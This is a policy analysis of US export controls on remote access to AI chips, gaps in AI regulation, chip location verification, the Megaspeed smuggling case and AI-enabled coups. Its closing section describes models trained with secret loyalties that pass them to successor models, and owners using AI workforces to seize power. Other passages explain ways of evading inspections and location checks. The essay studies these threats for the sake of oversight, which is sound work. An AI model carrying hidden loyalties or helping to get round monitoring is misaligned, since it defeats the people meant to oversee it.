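The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

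The central provision, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires an exporter to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to or for companies from certain countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in the US export list called Group D:5. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

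TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number. NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, which the export rules do not count. So the calculation is:

*3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip*

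*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips*

Using 16-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers that are twice as long. TechCrunch's estimate, which The Vanguard USA report repeats, is about 750 H100s.

The 12 million threshold applies to the computing power a provider supplies to companies from the listed countries, not to the size of its farm. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the threshold is low by earlier standards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

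BIS anticipated that providers might spread a customer over several buildings, so the threshold applies across "linked data centres", which share resources and work as a single pool. This works well against training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly, but less well against agents. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers and run about 300 agents at each, and the 3,000 agents could cooperate by sending each other ordinary messages. It is doubtful that the sites would count as linked.

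The threshold also allows more work on newer hardware. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or 60,000 TPP, so 200 of them reach the limit. At the rates Artificial Analysis measured, those 200 chips could run about 11,500 agents, compared with about 1,050 on 750 H200s. Nvidia's tuning may account for some of the gap, but a TPP limit doesn't hold the number of agents constant.

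The rule requires an exporter to get information about the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls the companies that rent from it. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag, and unless the exporter resolves it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

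Computing power is also "for" a Chinese company when an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company, rents the chips and trains models for the Chinese company.

Duties can also arise long after the sale. The National Law Review (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts using chips it already has to supply a listed company above the threshold, it needs authorisation for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The main exception is for computing used exclusively to recommend products or content, which the exporter must still report to BIS.

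Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Exports to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between pre-approved parties.

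### What the remote-access rule leaves alone

The biggest omission is domestic use. WilmerHale describes the licence requirement as applying to exports "to any foreign country". An American company that buys chips from an American supplier and installs them in Ohio is not exporting them, so it can run any model on any number of chips without a licence under this rule. A farm in Ohio could apparently even rent chips to a Chinese company without triggering the new data centre control, though other sanctions and export rules might apply.

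Abroad, the rule depends mostly on who the customer is rather than what the customer does. A German company could run 40,000 agents on chips in Norway with no human supervision and no approval from BIS. A Chinese university that wanted 800 chips to study proteins would be much more likely to face restrictions. This makes sense for a rule intended to stop rivals from using American technology. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes the department's aim of keeping sensitive technology from people who might use it against US national security, but the rule does not cover an American owner who might do so.

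The rule could also fail in court. BIS had previously advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026, and The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators were considering related proposals in November. The bill had not become law when BIS acted. A data centre that had never imported a chip itself could reasonably argue that Congress gave BIS no power over it.

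### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promises are sensible, and a company that breaks them can face public criticism, but no court can enforce them.

Most of the accord's signatories are AI developers. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own the chips at three of the five largest known AI farms, did not sign, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which use those farms, did. The accord therefore covers the developers of the most advanced models fairly well, but not a private owner who has downloaded a model and has no reputation to lose.

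### Five invented farms

The gaps are easier to see with particular owners. Suppose that the first three farms below are in the United States.

The developer is a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue. It has trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses it only internally.

The open-weight firm has 50,000 H100s and has not trained any models. At 0.43 agents per chip, it can run about 21,500 agents, which together work as many hours as 105,000 full-time employees.

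The special-purpose company belongs to twelve investors with equal shares, none of whom controls it. It has trained a model in California using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but has not earned anything yet.

The rental provider is a Malaysian company that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese customer.

The volunteer network resembles the one that trained Covenant-72B.

| Rule | Developer, internal use only | Open-weight firm | Special-purpose company | Rental provider | Volunteer network |
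|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, including internal use | No | Partly: incident reports but no framework | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, if it trains or runs the model in New York | No | Partly, if it has a connection to New York | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, if the model stays outside the EU | No | No, if the model stays outside the EU | No | Light duties if it offers the model in the EU |
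| EU and UK electricity rules | No | No | No | No | Only for members with large sites there |
| Remote-access rule | No | No | No | Yes | No, at this size |
| White House accord | Only if it signed | No | No | No | No |

The developer has the most duties, even though its model has no outside users. It must write down how it will manage the risks and report what it finds. It does not need permission to run the model, and no inspector will check whether its summaries are accurate.

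The special-purpose company shows how a revenue threshold can fail. With no revenue of its own and no affiliates, it is not a large developer, even though its model is well above the compute threshold. California's affiliate test does block the simplest workaround, which is for a rich parent company to put its model in a subsidiary with no income. But twelve equal investors might each be too small to count as controlling the company, unless a court found that they acted together. The revenue threshold also applies to the previous calendar year, so if the company earned its first billion dollars in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028.

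If the special-purpose company had only owned the buildings, as at Hyperion, it would have had no duties under SB 53. Those duties would have applied to the tenant that trained the model.

The rental provider supplies almost 32 million TPP to its Chinese customer, more than twice the limit, so it needs a licence by February. If it replaced that customer with a Malaysian company running the same agents, the data centre control would no longer apply, but the provider would still need a licence for any further chips because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

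The volunteer network is small enough to avoid nearly all of these laws. Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of the computing power that would trigger SB 53. The network averaged 16.9 participants with eight B200 chips each, or about 5 million TPP, so it would be below the export limit even if every user were Chinese. The model is large enough to count as general-purpose in the EU, but models with open weights and a free licence are exempt from much of the paperwork there. Avoiding these laws matters little while such networks produce models as weak as Covenant-72B.

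The open-weight firm is the serious gap in these laws. No AI law on the list applies to it, even though it can do more work than most of the companies they cover. If it moved to the EU, it would have to report its electricity use. If its agents broke into a hospital's network, none of these rules would require the firm to tell anyone, though data protection law or criminal law might.

### Checks on everyone who rents chips

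One way to narrow the gap is to extend know-your-customer checks to all large rentals, at home and abroad. Under the remote-access rule, foreign data centres are already expected to find out who owns their customers. A January notice from BIS (Federal Register, 2026) also requires buyers of chips licensed for export to China to screen for unauthorised remote users. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that trained powerful models, but it had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office.

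Under a general version, anyone renting out more than, say, 12 million TPP would have to record who the customer is, who owns it and who can give the system instructions. The provider would keep these records and give them to any investigator with legal grounds to ask. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, police who traced the agents to a rental provider could find the customer within hours.

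Privacy is a weak objection to identity checks at this scale, though a reasonable one in general. Renting 750 H100s costs about $10 million a year, so the checks would affect hardly any private individuals, and a bank would already ask similar questions before lending a company that much. Competitors could still learn from a leak who is planning something large. The objection would be much stronger if providers had to read what their customers' agents wrote, but an ownership check doesn't require that.

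A thorough check would also cost little. If it took $20,000 of staff time, it would add 0.2 per cent to the first year's rent.

The main weakness of these checks is that a customer could give its true name and owners and still use the agents for fraud. The checks also do not cover owners who do not rent computing power, such as the open-weight firm.

### A register of large farms

A register would cover those owners, and the United States briefly had the beginnings of one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

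The open-weight firm's 50,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster would have fallen about 1 per cent short of the reporting threshold. The firm could have had almost any number of such clusters at separate sites without reporting them, because the order counted each site separately.

A better register would have a lower threshold and count all the chips that one owner and its affiliates control, wherever they are. It would record who owns the chips, who operates the site, which models run there, who has their weights and who writes their instructions. The owner would update it when a major user changed, as when Anthropic took over the computing power at Colossus 1. Malaysia may be moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use,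 The Vanguard USA reported.

Dishonest owners may not register, and small farms are easier to hide than large ones. The open-weight firm's chips would draw about 64 megawatts, which it could not hide from the electricity company, and the chip maker would have a record of selling them. If sellers and power companies also had to report large customers, an official could check these reports against the register. A farm of 750 H100s needs less than a megawatt and could fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. A determined owner could probably keep a farm of that size off the register, particularly by using second-hand chips, and a rule that depends on size is unlikely to prevent that.

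An owner could also move abroad. That would be harder than for most businesses, because the new site would need chips, and the United States controls the export of the best ones. But the licence requirement for the five countries exempts American companies, so BIS would have to add a condition about registration to use the requirement against such a move.

Of the proposals here, registration would close the largest gap for the least money. Somebody outside the company would know whom to call, and an owner who lied about a large farm would be breaking a law before any harm occurred. Registration would not make the farm safe. A company that already keeps an inventory of its chips could fill in the form in days rather than months.

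### Licences, and who would issue them

A licence would go further by requiring the owner to get permission before running many copies of a capable system. Its conditions could address the failures already described. For instance, the owner might have to keep logs that the agents cannot edit, have people from two different companies approve new instructions, and show that staff can shut everything down within minutes.

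A licensing law would need a threshold that reflects the danger, and neither training compute nor the number of chips does that alone. The threshold could combine a model's ability with the number of copies running. A public body, rather than each owner, could test each major open-weight model once and publish the maximum number of agents that anyone may run without a licence. This limit would be imperfect because an owner can make a model more dangerous by retraining it, and the tests would have to be repeated as software improved.

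Waiting six months for a licence could ruin a small company, while Google could easily afford the lawyers. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a licence that applied to 750 chips would burden them. Starting at 10,000 chips or more would spare most of them but would leave thousands of agents outside the licensing system.

Licences give the state power over who may run a large AI system, which is the most difficult objection to them. An official can refuse a critic and approve a friend. A president planning an AI-enabled coup could use a licensing office to remove private rivals who might have resisted. A register carries less of this risk because it gives the government information but no veto. However, a complete list of the country's AI chips would still help a government that wanted to seize them.

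Legislators could reduce the danger by writing the criteria into the law, letting applicants appeal to a court, and sending every refusal to a committee that includes opposition members. They would also have to apply the same conditions to the government's own farms. The existing SB 53 instead excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a licensing law copied those exemptions, an intelligence agency could hire a company to run a million agents without permission, while a private owner would need permission to run 20,000.

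## What outsiders can find out about a private server farm

A register of server farms is of little use if officials cannot check what the owners tell them. Officials would need to know where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them and what they compute. A Singaporean company may own chips in a Malaysian building while a Chinese customer runs models on them over the internet, so officials cannot tell from the building's location who owns the chips, who uses them or what they compute.

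### What each kind of evidence can show

A satellite image can show a large building, its electrical substation and the cooling equipment around it. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate how much power the computers draw by measuring the cooling equipment. This works well for a farm like Colossus 2. But a farm of 750 H100s could be in an ordinary commercial building, which looks the same from above whatever is inside.

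The electricity company knows how large the site's connection is, how much power it uses each hour and who pays the bill, though that may be the landlord. Hourly power use gives a hint about the work, because demand from customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run keeps the chips busy for weeks. But AI agents that work through the night could produce a pattern much like training.

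Sales records show who paid for the chips but may reveal little about where they went. In early 2025, Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. According to Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025), Nvidia explained that its filings list where customers are billed, not where products are shipped, and that many customers use Singaporean companies to buy products for the United States and Europe. Shipping records may also stop at the first border. In a separate fraud case that year, which began with an anonymous tip-off, Singapore traced servers to Malaysia but could not tell whether they had gone further. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam: "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

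Company registers give the legal owner, the directors and sometimes the accounts. They do not list customers, and a director may be acting for somebody else.

Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. If they also see the contracts and user accounts, they can learn who rents the machines. However, they see only what is there on the day they visit. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US criminal case in which prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. The case, which prosecutors have yet to prove in court, concerns a company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers.

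A chip can also help to establish its own location by answering a signal, which is harder to fake than a delivery note.

| Evidence | Where the chips are | Who owns them | Who uses them | What they compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites only | No | No | No |
| Power records | Yes, if the load is large enough to stand out | Perhaps, from the bill | Perhaps, from the bill | A hint from the pattern of use |
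| Chip sales records | The billing address or first delivery | The first buyer | No | No |
| Company registers | No | The legal owner | No | No |
| Inspections | Yes, on that day | Often | If inspectors see contracts and accounts | If inspectors see the logs |
| Signals from chips | Within a certain distance | No | No | No |

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. A chip can be in only one place, whereas the data and algorithms that AI also needs are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send across a border in seconds.

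The paper gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily. Large farms are detectable because they need so much power and cooling. Compute is excludable, meaning a government or supplier can stop somebody from getting it. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they can perform. Finally, a few companies control the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

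The argument is stronger for training a leading model than for running one, because running one takes far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues accepted that better hardware and algorithms would let people do more with less computing power, and these improvements have already made small farms more important. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured, a rack of 72 GB300 chips could run about 4,100 agents, which very roughly matches the earlier estimate for 10,000 H100s. The rack is about the size of a very large fridge, so satellites cannot find it inside a building.

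An owner who only wants to run agents can also scatter the hardware, for example by keeping one rack in each of ten rented rooms. Each room would use too little electricity to attract attention. Someone with the sales records could still add up the ten purchases, unless the owner bought the racks through ten companies.

A government may know the exact number and location of a rental provider's chips without knowing who uses them. But renting leaves payment and login records with the provider, so officials who can get those records may learn more about a renter than about an owner who uses the chips privately.

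Compute is still easier to control than a file of weights, but mainly before the chips change hands. A government can refuse an export licence, but once the chips are spread across several rented rooms, it has to find them before it can do anything about them.

### Megaspeed's accounts and owners

Megaspeed, a Singaporean rental provider, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The US government is investigating whether the company smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities had not announced charges against it by late November 2026.

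Megaspeed's public records show how quickly it grew. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Yet its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments in 2024. Leases or credit from suppliers might explain how it acquired so much with so little cash.

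Another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. Swiftdata was set up in October 2023, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both companies. Swiftdata shares an address with one of them, the company secretary. None of this is improper in itself, since company secretaries often work for several firms. But looking up Megaspeed's owner does not reveal who paid for the chips.

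ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer. The United States tolerated such rentals of computing power at the time, before the remote-access rule of November 2026. The separate suspicion of smuggling concerns whether chips that should have stayed in Southeast Asia physically went to China.

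### Who inspected Megaspeed, and what they concluded

The US Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of their investigation on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises that timeline. The table adds later events and events involving Singapore and Megaspeed's landlord.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
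| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
| October 2025 | Singapore's police say they are investigating possible breaches of local law |
| December 2025 | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Nvidia reports that its own inquiry found no diversion |
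| April 2026 | A landlord in Malaysia ends Megaspeed's contract |
| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Megaspeed on a trade blacklist |
| Late November 2026 | Bloomberg reports on restricted Nvidia hardware at a site in Shanghai |

The Justice Department took over the lead after the June inspection, and its investigation is now a criminal one.

Nvidia also visited Megaspeed's sites several times. In December 2025, it told Bloomberg that it had seen nothing improper there and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. In autumn 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that it had studied all of Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

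Huang gave a less reassuring account to a Senate committee on 3 December. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, he said Nvidia had banned sales to Megaspeed because some Megaspeed employees did not want visiting Nvidia staff to examine their systems. The ban came six months before Nvidia told Bloomberg that nothing looked wrong. Both accounts can be true, because a visitor can count every machine in a room without being allowed to see what runs on it. Huang told the senators he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, but acknowledged that it might have been smuggling them in 2025.

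The blacklisting is not a finding of guilt either. The department cited a "significant risk" of the listed companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The list also included Swiftdata and a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which said it had never diverted restricted chips.

The day after the blacklisting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government did not have full information on where the chips ended up. It had asked the United States for help, but "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore was still trying to identify the end users and verify the transaction documents more than a year after its police announced their investigation.

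### The documents from Shanghai

Bloomberg's reporters learned more about the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai, from loan documents. The Straits Times published their report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Alice Huang, a former managing director of Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang, has ties to several companies that invested in the data centre.

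A Chinese company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of Nvidia chips at the site as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The reporters entered a serial number from the bank's filing in a public warranty database. They found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made the rack and that its model name matched a GB300 system with 72 chips. Exporters have always needed a US licence to send such a system to China. Gigabyte declined to say who had first bought the rack.

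A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a server with slightly older GB200 chips and 32 servers with H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, the H200 servers would hold 256 chips. The papers gave no serial numbers for them, so they were harder to trace.

Customs records also show that in May 2025 Kezhan received $11 million worth of goods by air from Malaysia, described in the paperwork as "storage chassis". The roughly 42 units cost about $264,000 each, which is far too much for a storage chassis but normal for a server with H100 or H200 chips. The shipment also had the product code for computing servers. The price and product code are strong circumstantial evidence that the description was wrong, though they do not prove which chips were inside.

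The connection to Megaspeed is less certain. Shuoyao confirmed that it provided services to Megaspeed and said the relationship was "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Shanghai project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted Nvidia hardware to the site, and the documents do not show who moved the rack to China.

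The plans for the site mention up to 800,000 servers, and the loan papers cover a tiny fraction of them. The loan papers identify some hardware and the companies that claimed to own it, but not who used it or what they used it for.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly facts about a large owner of chips can emerge, although it concerns export rules and no AI catastrophe followed from it. Two governments with the power to inspect the company had spent more than a year on the case, yet the most specific public evidence about the Shanghai hardware came from borrowers seeking a loan.

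### Measuring distance by delay

A location check could have flagged the rack in Shanghai earlier if the rack had been connected to the internet. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

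A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server then measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so:

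*greatest possible distance in km = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in nearby Johor, Malaysia. If the response arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

The chip's signing time and indirect cable routes add to the delay, so the chip is normally closer than the formula suggests. A cheat can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot speed up light in a fibre to make it look closer. A radio link could make it look somewhat closer, because radio waves travel faster in air, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector would use 750 kilometres as the limit in this example to allow for this.

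A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. Checks near a border also need landmark servers close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that answers a server there in 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, since another machine near the landmark server could then answer in the chip's place. And a smuggler can keep the chip off the internet. Officials would have to inspect chips that don't respond, some of which would turn out to be broken or in storage.

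The cost seems small. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s. The commercial objection is more serious, because foreign customers may not want chips that report to a trusted server in another country and could buy from China's Huawei instead.

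Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can track where chips are. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that rental providers outside the United States would have to use it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the requirement or punish providers that refuse.

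Older chips may be a weak point. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the software runs on three generations of chips but can cryptographically prove the identity of only the two newer ones. The H100 belongs to the oldest generation. The article also notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

### The Chip Security Act and Foster's licences

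The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law then, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

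The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could require signals from the chips, or accept inspections or sworn statements by companies instead, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which draws on MIT Technology Review. Signals are the hardest of these to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

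Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version requires only "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice so that an owner cannot move the chips beforehand. The department would also have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first criticism is clearly right, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips for the day.

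The industry's trade association told lawmakers that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this.

Even in its strictest form, the Act would cover only chips that leave the United States, so it would not apply to a private server farm in Ohio. It also would not let anyone switch off a chip that was found in the wrong country.

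Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Reuters reported an earlier version of the idea, in which a chip without a valid export licence would not start. If the new bill also covered chips inside the United States, it could apply to an American owner who has downloaded a model and has no duties under the AI laws of late 2026.

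Licences that chips check electronically would be much easier to enforce than paper ones, because the authorities could stop a farm without finding it. The same power would increase the usual danger of licensing, that officials will favour their friends, and a government could disable a critic's computers remotely. A thief who stole the key for issuing licences could approve any farm, and a fault in the licensing system could stop everyone's chips, including those in hospitals. Nvidia opposes building any remote "kill switch" into its products. Licences that lasted several months would reduce the damage from a fault, but they would also let a smuggler's chips keep working until the licences expired.

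Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use would let officials make a simpler check by comparing the two figures. For example, 10,000 H100s draw almost 13 megawatts when busy. If a company had imported that many and its site never drew more than 4 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. That would justify a visit, although officials still wouldn't know who was using the chips or why.

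### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

An inspector could most easily find out what a server farm computes by reading everything on its machines. No owner would readily agree to that, because it would expose the model weights, the training data and customers' private files. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check particular facts about the computation while keeping the rest secret.

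*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method for inspecting training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short number that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep records of the training data and of how the weights changed during training. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which training run produced them. They could also repeat a few short stretches of the run and check that the results matched, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

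Inspectors could look for a hidden training run by checking a small random sample of a farm's chips. If the run uses 5 per cent of the chips, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the run uses. The sample can be the same size whether the farm has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But inspectors need a complete list of the chips to sample from, so the method depends on the sales records and location checks being right. They would also have to repeat the sampled chips' calculations on machines that both sides trusted, perhaps inside the owner's building so that the weights don't leak.

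Cryptography offers a stricter guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) used one to prove that a language model had produced a given output with a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. Creating the proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, while the model's own calculation takes a modern chip well under a second. An owner could prove how a few randomly chosen outputs were produced, but could not do so for all the work of 40,000 agents.

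Some recent AI chips, including the H100, can sign a statement about the software they have loaded while keeping the data in their memory encrypted. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the inspector has to trust the chip's maker and already know what the approved software does.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed six approaches that governments might combine, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They thought the combination promising but found that most of the technology still had to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it. Companies could offer whistleblowers a safe channel now, and an employee who can read the agents' instructions may know things that no device could measure.

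Most of this research is about how much computing someone does or which model they run. The purpose of the computing is much harder to verify. The same weights, running on the same chips and approved software, can find flaws in a hospital's network to repair them or to break in. To tell the difference, an inspector needs some information about the instructions and the results, which are often what the owner most wants to protect. As a compromise, both sides could agree on a monitoring program that runs inside the farm's protected memory and reports only the number of suspicious tasks. This would keep the details private, but the inspector would have to trust a program that can raise false alarms and miss real attacks.

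## The first danger: the people in charge use the system to gain power

If inspectors can count a server farm's chips but cannot find out what its AI agents are for, they cannot rule out that the owner is using the agents to take over a country. This could happen without any malfunction, because the AI would only have to do what its owner asked.

The argument that this could happen has five premises:

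1. Seizing and keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people.
2. A sufficiently capable AI workforce could do the work of those people.
3. A few people could direct that workforce without anyone else's consent.
4. Nobody outside could stop them in time.
5. Somebody in that position would try.

If all five premises are true, somebody will sooner or later use a server farm to seize power, and nobody will stop them. The third premise has good support, since a single employee could redirect all 52,000 agents on the twelve firms' farm. The other four are easier to dispute.

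### How a small group takes over a country

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to seize important buildings and announce they are in charge. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state gradually takes control of the courts and the legislature, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks established democracies resist military coups well but are more vulnerable to executive ones.

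A military coup does not need the support of most of the army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters often capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, even soldiers who dislike the new rulers assume that everyone else has accepted them. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, which would be roughly one to three thousand soldiers.

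These cases weaken the first premise a little, but staying in power takes far more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. Even if no soldier resists a coup, officials and employees can undo it by refusing to work. A ruler with a capable AI workforce could replace them.

### Forethought's three risk factors

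Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI would make coups easier. One is that an AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leader. In one of the study's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. A human soldier might refuse an illegal order that some of these robots would carry out.

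A model could also have a secret loyalty. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI and tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model helps to design its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually an army installs a model that serves the chief executive, and no other human knows about the loyalty.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

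| Risk factor | What a private farm supplies by itself | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to institutional leaders | Agents that obey the owner inside the company | An army or government replaces its people with AI that obeys one leader |
| Secret loyalties | The computing power to train a loyalty into a model | An army, government or other important institution installs the model |
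| Exclusive access | A large workforce of experts, if nobody else has a model as good | The owner finds a way to turn this advantage into physical or political power |

Exclusive access is the only risk factor that does not depend on anyone else installing the AI, but it requires an exceptional model as well as the chips. A firm that runs an open-weight model does not have exclusive access, because rivals can download the same model. The danger of a coup therefore comes mainly from leading developers and the politicians who might work with them. A firm that uses an open-weight model and is not covered by the AI laws is more likely to commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks than to attempt a coup.

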